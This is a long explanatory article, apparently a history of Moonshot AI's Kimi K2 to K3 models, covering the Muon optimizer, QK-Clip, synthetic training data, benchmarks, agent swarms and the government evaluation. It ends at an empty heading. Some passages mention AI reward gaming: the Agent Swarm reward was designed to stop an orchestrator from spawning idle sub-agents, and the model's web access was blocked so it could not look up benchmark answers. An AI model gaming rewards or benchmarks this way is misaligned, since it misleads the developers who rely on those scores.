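Many people in the Chinese AI industry doubted that Moonshot would survive, according to the Financial Times profile carried by Acento. Larger competitors had overtaken its chatbot, some of Yang's former investors were pursuing their claim, and the cost of training models and hiring researchers was soaring. Moonshot had also denied reports that Yang and a co-founder had sold some of their own shares during an early funding round. The profile appeared just after K3's success, when emphasizing earlier troubles made for a better story, but Moonshot's 2024 revenue of $2.4 million suggests the doubts were reasonable.

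Yang responded by cutting the advertising budget, abandoning the K1 line of models and concentrating on a more ambitious K2, Caixin Global reports. According to the Financial Times, he also committed Moonshot to releasing its most advanced models for anyone to download and gave up trying to make money from the chatbot. Moonshot kept Kimi running and continued to sell developers access to its models, so the newspaper overstates the change when it says he decided to concentrate exclusively on training.

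Dropping K1 was the most surprising of these decisions, because K1.5 had just matched o1 in mathematics and every competitor now wanted reasoning models. But reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing behaviour more probable, so it depends on what the model learned in pretraining. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a strong pretrained model it had released a month earlier. In its later launch post, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot called pretraining "the crucial foundation" for agents.

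Moonshot also had financial reasons to change course. Caixin Global reports that DeepSeek's progress shifted investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality. Moonshot could not count on raising money for another advertising campaign.

Days after K2's release, Moonshot employee Justin Wong wrote on his blog that many colleagues had welcomed R1's success because it showed that a good model was its own best promotion, and regretted only that Moonshot had not shown this first. He said he had proposed some fairly radical changes at a meeting early in the year, and that Yang had gone further, including by ending work on K1. Wong had a new product to promote, but his account of K1 matches Caixin's.

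He also explained why Moonshot released the weights. His first reason was reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted far less discussion. He also expected outside developers to improve the software around the model, and said a company has less room to hide faults in a model that anyone can run.

Moonshot began releasing its work well before K2. In February 2025 it published Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Moonlight served mainly to demonstrate a way to train models with less compute.

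### How Muon changes a model's parameters

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to change a model's parameters after each batch of text. The program first calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Most large models had used an optimizer called AdamW, which treats every parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters with small gradients therefore move about as far as those with large ones.

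Most parameters, however, belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in late 2024, works on a whole matrix at once:

1. It adds the new gradient $G_t$ to a fading sum of earlier ones, $M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t$, with $\mu$ usually 0.95.
2. It orthogonalises the result. Any matrix can be written as $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the change along each. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal to 1, leaving $O=UV^{\top}$.
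3. It subtracts a small multiple of $O$ from the parameters.

A matrix of four numbers shows the difference:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix contains two changes, one with strength 9 and one with strength 1. On its first step, AdamW would reduce each entry to its sign and produce four 1s. That update contains only the stronger change, and the weaker one has vanished. Muon would produce

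$$O=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which contains both changes at equal strength. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, explain the benefit in these terms. Orthogonalising stops the parameters from learning along only a few dominant directions.

Calculating the strengths exactly would take too long for large matrices. Muon instead divides $M$ by its overall size to get $X$, then repeats a calculation that needs only multiplication and addition, called a Newton–Schulz iteration:

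$$X\leftarrow aX+b\,(XX^{\top})X+c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

with $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.7750$ and $c=2.0315$. Each round changes a strength $x$ into $ax+bx^3+cx^5$. In the example, the two strengths start at 0.99 and 0.11 and after five rounds are 0.70 and 0.75. That is close enough in practice. Liu, Su and colleagues found that ten rounds gave a more accurate result but no better model.

### Moonshot's changes and the claim of double efficiency

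Jordan's group had tested Muon on small models. When Moonshot's researchers trained larger models on more text, Muon's advantage shrank because some parameters kept growing until the number format could no longer store them precisely. The researchers added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and was already standard in AdamW. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay ended with a lower error than either AdamW or the original Muon.

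They also corrected the size of the updates. For a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, orthogonalising produces numbers with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, so large matrices moved too little and small ones too much. The revised rule is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\left(0.2\,O_t\sqrt{\max(A,B)}+\lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

where $W$ is the matrix of parameters, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the amount of weight decay. The square root cancels the effect of shape, and the 0.2 brings the updates to about the size of AdamW's. Developers could then reuse settings they had already tuned for AdamW, which saves a great many trial runs.

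Liu, Su and colleagues estimated that, with these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training computation. That was an unusually large saving for a company with few chips and a limited supply of good text.

Outside researchers have also found an advantage for Muon, but not always one that large. *Muon* (2025) found almost the same figure, 48% to 52%, but with small models. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW more carefully and found in September 2025 that the speed advantage of optimizers like Muon fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. This result is the most relevant to K2 because K2 was trained with very large batches of 67 million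 tokens.

Muon also has drawbacks. *Dion3* (2026) points out that AdamW's work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas orthogonalising a square matrix with twice as many rows and columns takes about eight times as long. Large models are also spread over many chips, so the pieces of a matrix have to be collected before Muon can process it. Liu, Su and colleagues wrote software to do this efficiently and released it with Moonlight. Muon partly makes up for the extra work by using less memory, since it stores one running total per parameter where AdamW stores two.

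### The instability and QK-Clip

Muon caused another problem as Moonshot moved towards a trillion parameters. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a trial model with 53 billion parameters in which some attention scores soon passed 1,000.

Each attention head in a layer uses one matrix, $W_q$, to calculate a query for the current token and another, $W_k$, to calculate a key for each earlier token. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, called a logit, then uses an exponential function to convert the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the share. When scores reach the hundreds, a head may put nearly all its attention on one token, and a small change in the parameters can abruptly shift that attention to another. The model's error may then jump, or training may fail.

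Moonshot saw such scores more often with Muon than with AdamW. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) traces Muon's instability to the step that makes it effective, which equalises strong and weak directions.

The existing remedies did not suit K2. One caps the attention scores after the model calculates them, but the queries and keys can still keep growing. Another rescales every query and key to a standard size, but K2's full keys are not available to rescale when the model is running. This is because K2 used multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that saves memory by storing a compressed version of the keys.

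QK-Clip shrinks the matrices themselves. After each update, the training program looks up the highest score $S^h_{\max}$ that head $h$ produced in the batch and calculates

$$\gamma_h=\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}\right),\qquad W^h_q\leftarrow\sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W^h_q,\qquad W^h_k\leftarrow\sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W^h_k$$

where $\tau$ is the limit, 100 for K2. If a head's highest score is 400, $\gamma_h$ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. The program halves both matrices, and the same two tokens would now score $0.5\times0.5\times400=100$. A head whose highest score is 80 has a $\gamma_h$ of 1 and doesn't change.

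In K2, all the heads share the part of each key that represents position, so shrinking it would affect heads that had no problem. The program leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma_h$. If 100 of the 400 points came from position, the content part would fall from 300 to 75 and the position part from 100 to 25, again totaling 100. Moonshot named the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip." For K3, Moonshot later applied Muon itself to each head separately.

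During K2's training, the highest attention scores rose quickly to the limit of 100, stayed there for about the first 30% of the run, and then fell even though the limit hadn't changed. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error. This matters commercially because a failed run can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

Moonshot did not train a second K2 without QK-Clip, so the smooth run doesn't prove that the method was necessary. The 53-billion-parameter trial makes that plausible, and other developers were convinced enough to copy the method. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon and the same limit of 100, raised to 200 for long texts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes MuonClip as a built-in option in Nvidia's training software.

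Liu, Wang and Luo object that QK-Clip depends on the design of the attention layers and does nothing for instability elsewhere in a model. They propose restraining Muon's updates instead. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that clipping made results worse in further training of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model whose scores were already as high as about 4,800 but were not growing. High scores are therefore not always a sign of trouble, and QK-Clip is best understood as a remedy for runaway growth in pretraining.

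### K2's design and its training text

K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active, and its design closely follows DeepSeek V3. Liu Shaowei, a Moonshot engineer, said after the release that the team had tried many alternatives before training and none had clearly beaten V3's structure, so they decided not to be different for the sake of it. This fits Yang's distrust of elaborate designs.

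Moonshot changed the proportions of V3's design. K2 has 384 experts, compared with 256 in V3. Both use eight per token, plus one that is always active. In small experiments, models with K2's ratio of 48 experts for every one used per token reached the same error as models with a ratio of eight, with 41% less computation. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Keeping 128 would have lowered the error by only about 1%, but would have raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83%. Agents accumulate long records of their work, so it was sensible to accept a slightly higher error for that saving.

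By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, K2 took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, slightly fewer than V3, although it had over 50% more total parameters. Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, which Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between chips.

Moonshot had less good training text than it wanted. Training a model repeatedly on the same articles brings diminishing gains, and the model may memorise the wording, so Moonshot had another language model rewrite factual texts in different styles and from different points of view. For long documents, Moonshot split the text into pieces, had them rewritten in order with the earlier text as context, and checked that the new versions kept the meaning.

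The company tested this by asking an early version of K2 short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes through the original text, and 27.4% after ten passes through one rewritten version. One pass through each of ten different rewritten versions raised the score to 28.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first rewrite, and Moonshot rewrote each of its other large collections of factual text at most twice. It also rewrote mathematical documents in a style similar to study notes. *Kimi K2* acknowledges that rewriting can introduce errors and that keeping facts accurate across many subjects remains difficult.

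Moonshot had made its name with long context, but it trained K2 mostly on short passages of 4,096 tokens. Only 60 billion training tokens came in passages of 32,000. Engineers then extended the context window to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the model represents position.

### Practice with simulated tools

The internet has many finished programs but few complete records of someone using tools to finish a job, so Moonshot made its own. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, the code-sharing site, and had language models invent over 20,000 more for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different tools and instructions, and gave each a set of tasks with written criteria for success.

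Some language models acted as users with different ways of talking. Another simulated the tools and kept track of what each action had changed, so that an agent that cancelled a booking would find it gone later. This simulator sometimes made a tool fail, to give the agent practice in recovering. A judge model checked each attempt against the criteria, and Moonshot trained K2 only on the attempts that passed.

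Moonshot also used real environments for programming, because a simulated tool may behave differently from a real one and a judge model can be wrong. It built these environments from software projects on GitHub, where tests show whether a fix works. Its system could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

Moonshot then trained K2 with the reinforcement learning method from k1.5. For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot kept retraining this judging ability on tasks with known answers, so that K2's judgments would not drift too far from measurable results. Unlike k1.5, K2 did not reason at length. Moonshot set a token limit for each kind of task and penalised answers that exceeded it.

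### A laboratory of about 300 people

Moonshot had about 300 employees, a small fraction of the number at Alibaba or ByteDance. In an interview with Zhang Xiaojun in August 2025, Yang used terms from model training to describe how he managed them. He preferred reinforcement learning, setting a goal and rewarding results, to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples of what to do. He also saw a danger that people, like models, might find a way to earn the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

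The founders remained close to the research. The Muon study has 28 authors, including all four technical founders, Yang, Zhou Xinyu, Wu Yuxin and Zhang Yutao, and Zhou is the contact for questions. Readers can't tell from an author list how much each person did, but Moonshot's choice of Zhou as the contact suggests that his role was more than nominal.

The engineers also designed K2's training system to handle frequent changes in the number of chips available to the company. It could run on any multiple of 32 servers, or 256 chips, and used the same setup for small experiments as for the full model. Researchers could test an idea without setting up a new system, and less could go wrong when they moved the idea to the main run.

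Employees often describe Moonshot as a flat organisation where young researchers have unusual freedom. This is partly recruiting talk, since the company competes for graduates with firms that offer more security. Wong's story about the meeting partly supports the description, because an employee could propose abandoning established work, but Yang made the final decision. The marketing employee had much less freedom, and had to revise a campaign repeatedly for the founders in December 2024.

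### How K2 performed

Moonshot released K2, then the largest open-weight model, in July 2025. The table compares some of Moonshot's own results for K2 and other models that answered without reasoning at length. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and the telecom and retail tests simulate customer service. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MRCR tests whether a model can find the right item in a long text. The Claude figures for SWE-bench come from Anthropic.

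| Test | K2 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 65.8 | 38.8 | 54.6 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.7 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
| Tau2, telecom | 65.8 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| Tau2, retail | 70.6 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| SimpleQA | 31.0 | 27.7 | 42.3 | 15.9 | 22.8 |
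| MRCR | 55.0 | 50.8 | 66.9 | 74.4 | — |

K2's improvement over DeepSeek V3 in repairing software is the most impressive result, because the two models have similar designs and took a similar amount of computation to pretrain. It suggests K2's practice with tools and real programs produced much of the improvement, though the version of V3 tested dated from March and DeepSeek had not built it mainly for agents. K2 still scored about seven points below Claude.

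*Kimi K2* overstates the results for tool use. Its text says K2 substantially outperformed every other model on Tau2 and ACEBench, a similar test. But in the report's own figures, Claude Opus 4 scored slightly higher than K2 on Tau2 overall (67.6 to 66.1), and GPT-4.1 scored higher on ACEBench (80.1 to 76.5).

Moonshot had promoted Kimi for two years as the chatbot that could read a whole novel, but K2, its best model, was worse than its American rivals at finding information in long texts. Claude Sonnet 4 beat it by 19 points on MRCR, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it by almost 27.

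The mathematics scores make the decision to drop K1 look better. K2 scored 69.6 on the 2024 AIME without long reasoning, compared with 60.8 for the version of k1.5 that gave short answers. The full k1.5 still did better, at 77.5, so long reasoning could still improve K2 considerably.

### The licence and the reception

Moonshot released K2 under a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence lets people use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot also required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently, which affected very few companies. Competitors could host K2 without paying Moonshot, which they could not do on a large scale with K3.

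The response was quick. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models closely, called K2 the best open model in the world. On 16 July, the journal Nature covered it under a headline that called it "another DeepSeek moment". The comparison fits researchers' surprise better than K2's wider effect, because K2 caused nothing like the fall in share prices that followed R1.

On 17 July, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Arena, where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking was based on only a little over 3,000 votes, but it was useful because Moonshot did not choose the questions or the judges.

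## Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6, built to work as agents

K2 could use tools but did not reason at length. Moonshot added extended reasoning in K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. K2.5 added vision and groups of agents in January 2026, and K2.6 followed in April. All three kept K2's size of one trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, so their progress came from further training.

### Reasoning between tool calls

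K2 Thinking can pause its reasoning to use a tool. When it needs information, it writes a request, perhaps for a web search. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model reasons about them before choosing its next step. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the example of a doctoral-level mathematics problem that took 23 such rounds, and says the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. NVIDIA's developer page *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) repeats the claim that earlier models degraded after 30 to 50 calls.

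Long runs are difficult because small errors accumulate. If a model got 99% of its steps right, only about 13% of 200-step runs would contain no mistake, so it has to notice and fix its errors. The context window also fills up. When a test run exceeded K2 Thinking's 256,000-token limit, Moonshot's harness hid all the earlier tool results so the model could continue.

People who tried K2 Thinking in the Kimi chatbot at launch got a weaker version. To keep the chatbot fast, Moonshot gave the model fewer tools and allowed fewer tool calls, and it warned that performance might not match the published scores.

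### Four-bit weights

Moonshot released K2 Thinking with most of its parameters stored in four bits each, half as many as K2 used. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so these parameters have to be rounded. Rounding a finished model often does little harm to short answers, but a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens, and its errors can build up.

Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training. Late in training, the model made its predictions with rounded parameters, so it learned to work well despite the rounding. Moonshot rounded only the experts' parameters, which make up most of the model. The download shrank from just over 1 terabyte to 594 gigabytes, and the model generated text about twice as fast. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) points out that the whole-number format Moonshot chose suits pre-Blackwell Nvidia chips, which don't support the newer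 four-bit format.

K2 Thinking was still slow. Moonshot's standard service produced about eight tokens a second, and the model used an average of 30,000 tokens on each problem in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that speed, one problem would take about an hour. A faster service produced 50 tokens a second but cost $8 per million output tokens instead of $2.50.

### The scores and the $4.6 million

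Moonshot's best-known result for K2 Thinking was 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of thousands of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. The model used tools and answered only the text questions, because it could not read pictures. GPT-5 scored 41.7% on the same questions in Moonshot's own test, about three points lower. OpenAI had published a score of 35.2% for GPT-5, but that was on the full exam, which includes pictures. Moonshot blocked K2 Thinking's access to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data, because the model might find answers there. With access, it scored 51.3%.

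K2 Thinking scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, compared with 29.2% for people. It scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from K2's 65.8%.

Artificial Analysis ranked K2 Thinking first among open-weight models and second overall, behind GPT-5. It scored 93% on a simulated telecom help desk, the highest result the firm had measured, but came sixth and seventh on two of the three coding tests. It also used more tokens than any model before it, about twice as many as GPT-5. Running all the tests with K2 Thinking still cost 2.5 times less than with GPT-5, but nine times more than with DeepSeek V3.2.

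Many reports added that the model had cost only $4.6 million to train. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* traces the figure to CNBC, which cited one unnamed source. Moonshot's own marketing seems to have used it too. A launch-day post on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, opens with a greeting from the "Kimi Team" and describes the model as "trained for $4.6M". But on 11 November Yang told Reddit users that this was "not an official number". *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that he said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

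The $4.6 million may be only the price of computing for one successful run. Pretraining K2 took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations. H800 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need about 2.1 million chip-hours for that, or $4.2 million at a rent of $2 an hour. The figure would then leave out failed experiments, salaries, and probably most of the training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking.

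### The American government's evaluation

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on 12 December. It concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. R1-0528 is a May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

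| Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
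| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

K2 Thinking beat or equalled the DeepSeek models on every test. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the software repair results, where K2 Thinking led by 1.4 points, better than the CVE-Bench results, where it led by almost 14. K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. American models led most clearly in security and software, the two areas where a model has to act as an agent, and Moonshot had advertised those abilities most.

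On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for K2 Thinking was 15 points below Moonshot's. Moonshot had used its own harness, with instructions written for the task. CAISI's score for Claude Opus 4 was only about six points below Anthropic's. The two models were almost equal in their makers' published results but ten points apart in CAISI's tests.

CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the result for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

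A month after release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use such a large model, because a hosting company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. But the low count suggests that few researchers were experimenting with it on their own machines.

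### How K2.5 learned to see

K2.5 accepts images and video, so an agent using it can check whether a web page it has built looks right, which a text-only agent can't do. The model's visual encoder, MoonViT-3D, has about 400 million parameters. It cuts a picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, so attention can relate a word in the question to a part of the picture. MoonViT-3D handles pictures at their original resolution, which helps with small print in screenshots.

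For video, the encoder takes up to four consecutive frames at a time, lets their patches attend to one another, and then averages the patches from the same position. This fits four times as much video into the context window.

Developers often add images late in pretraining and in large amounts. *Kimi K2.5* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with including a small share of images from the start, keeping the total numbers of visual and text tokens the same. The model trained with early images scored 65.7 on reading text in images, compared with 61.5 for the one trained with late images, and did slightly better at coding. Adding images late also made the model temporarily worse at text.

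K2.5 could not follow this recipe fully, because Moonshot built it from a nearly finished K2 that had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Moonshot then trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and pictures. Pictures therefore arrived about halfway through the model's training, and in the experiment, starting halfway had given results between those of the other two options.

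Moonshot had few good examples of a model using tools on images, so it fine-tuned K2.5 on text examples alone. The model learned to write Python code to process images, for instance to separate objects from the background and count them. Moonshot then trained it with reinforcement learning on visual tasks, such as reading charts. Scores on text tests rose by about two points during this stage. Bai and colleagues believe the visual training improved the model's reasoning about text, but they report only before-and-after scores, so some of the gain may have come simply from more training.

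They also tried to make the model less wordy, after users complained that K2 Thinking was too wordy. Models trained under strict length limits stopped benefiting from extra time on hard problems, so the new method, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, the model can write at any length. In the other, a correct answer earns no reward if it exceeds a token budget, but the budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. On K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss in scores.

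### Learning to divide a task among agents

K2 Thinking had a "heavy" mode that made eight attempts at the same problem and combined them. With Agent Swarm, introduced in K2.5, one copy of the model, the orchestrator, instead splits up the task and creates sub-agents to work on the parts at the same time. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. Nobody defines the sub-agents' roles in advance, so the orchestrator might create a physics researcher for one task and a fact checker for another.

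Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. When a group of agents gets a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the plan was bad or one member made a mistake. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the sub-agents fixed and treated their reports as information from outside, like search results. They started with small sub-agents to save computation and later switched to larger ones. The reward was

$$r_{\text{PARL}}=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

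where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures how well the group did the task. The other two terms correct bad habits. Without a reward for creating sub-agents, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. But that reward alone would encourage it to create crowds of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when they complete their parts. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, and by the end only the result counts.

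Moonshot also limited how long each attempt could take, measured in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch ten sub-agents, of which nine need 10 steps each and one needs 30. The total is 121 steps, but only 31 are critical. Splitting the slowest agent's work evenly between two agents would reduce the critical steps to 16, while splitting any other agent's work would leave them at 31. The training tasks, such as searching many sources or reading large numbers of files, were too long for one agent to finish within the limit. The model received no instructions to work in parallel, but it did so more and more as training went on.

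The table compares K2.5 working alone, K2.5 with Agent Swarm, and Claude Opus 4.5. WideSearch requires collecting many facts into a complete list.

| Test | K2.5, one agent | K2.5, Agent Swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 37.0 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

Much of the swarm's 18-point gain on BrowseComp came from having more context, since each sub-agent has its own context window and returns only its findings. A single K2.5 agent often ran out of context on this benchmark, and it scored 74.9 when the harness cleared its history each time the window filled. The third test also favored the swarm, because Moonshot designed it to suit parallel work.

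Agent Swarm reached the same score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and it saved the most time when the target score was high. These figures measure only waiting time. A hundred sub-agents can finish sooner than one and still use far more computation, and the training limit did not discourage that.

### Independent scores for K2.5 and K2.6

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) called K2.5 the first leading open-weight model to accept images. The model scored 75% on a test of visual reasoning, about level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It still trailed Opus 4.5 in software repair, scoring 76.8 on SWE-bench Verified in Moonshot's own test, compared with 80.9.

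K2.6, released on 20 April, kept the same size and context window. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) placed it fourth on its general index, behind models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that all scored 57. The table shows the three Kimi models' results in the firm's tests. GDPval-AA rates models on office work such as preparing presentations, and the hallucination rate is how often a model guessed when it could not answer a question correctly.

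| Measure | K2 Thinking | K2.5 | K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | — | 47 | 54 |
| GDPval-AA rating | — | 1309 | 1520 |
| Hallucination rate | 74% | 64% | 39% |
| Reasoning tokens used on the index | 95 million | 82 million | 160 million |

K2 Thinking scored 67 on an older version of the index, so its score can't be compared with those from the newer version. The GDPval-AA ratings imply that K2.6 would win about 77% of direct comparisons with K2.5. K2.6 was also much more likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the answer. But it used almost twice as many tokens as K2.5, which undid the savings Moonshot had made with that model.

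Moonshot promoted K2.6 for very long jobs, including 13 hours of coding and five days of work without supervision. K2.7 Code followed in mid-June as an open-weight model for programmers. Moonshot presented it as the best coding model in the series and said it used tokens efficiently. Heavy token use had been K2.6's main weakness.

### American companies build on Kimi

Developers in the United States could use these models without dealing with Moonshot. Nvidia was hosting K2 Thinking by December 2025, and Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists it among the models customers can rent. Developers could also train the weights further and sell the result, as the makers of Cursor did.

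In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the AI coding program Cursor, launched a low-cost coding model called Composer 2. It acknowledged that the model was based on K2.5 only after others had reported it. Moonshot congratulated the company on 20 March in a post that Willison reproduced. It said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and noted that Anysphere had added its own pretraining and a large amount of reinforcement learning.

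K2.5's licence, like K2's, required large commercial products to display the Kimi name. The Decoder had suggested that Moonshot might have added this clause because American firms could adopt cheap Chinese models without telling anyone. Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of breaking the licence. It said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". By this account Cursor had permission to use the model, but it had still not told its customers where the model came from.

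Thinking Machines Lab, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also drew on K2.5 for Inkling, its first model, released in July 2026.

From April, the House Committee on Homeland Security pressed Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash about their use of Kimi for some engineering work. The risk depends partly on where the model runs, because a company that uses an American host doesn't have to send its code to Moonshot. But the weights keep whatever Moonshot's training put into them, including any political slant of the kind CAISI found in K2 Thinking, unless later training removes it.

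### What K3 inherited

For K2.5, Moonshot built a reinforcement learning system that could manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once. K3 kept Agent Swarm, which by then could use up to 300 sub-agents, and the four-bit weights that Moonshot had introduced with K2 Thinking. K3 could also read images from the start, a feature that the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) lists alongside the model's million-token context window.

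Moonshot also had a base of developers who already knew how to run and adapt its models, but it raised its price with K3. Although Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 on its index, a million output tokens now cost $15 instead of $4. The output for the same tests therefore cost about three times as much. Some developers stayed anyway, including Fireworks AI, which had hosted K2.5 for Cursor and used K3 as the base for its own model, Ember-1, in September.

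## How Kimi K3 was designed and released

Moonshot had published most of the ideas behind K3 before it launched the model. It introduced K3's main form of attention in October 2025 in *Kimi Linear*, a paper whose authors include Yang, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. It tested the method on a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. In 2026 it published Attention Residuals, a new way of passing information between layers. Moonshot called the two methods K3's "architectural backbone" in its launch post. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, described K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear.

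Moonshot made K3 wider, deeper and able to read longer texts than K2, all at once.

| | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Active share | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts to choose from in a layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 16 |
| Context window at launch | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

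### How Kimi Delta Attention updates its memory

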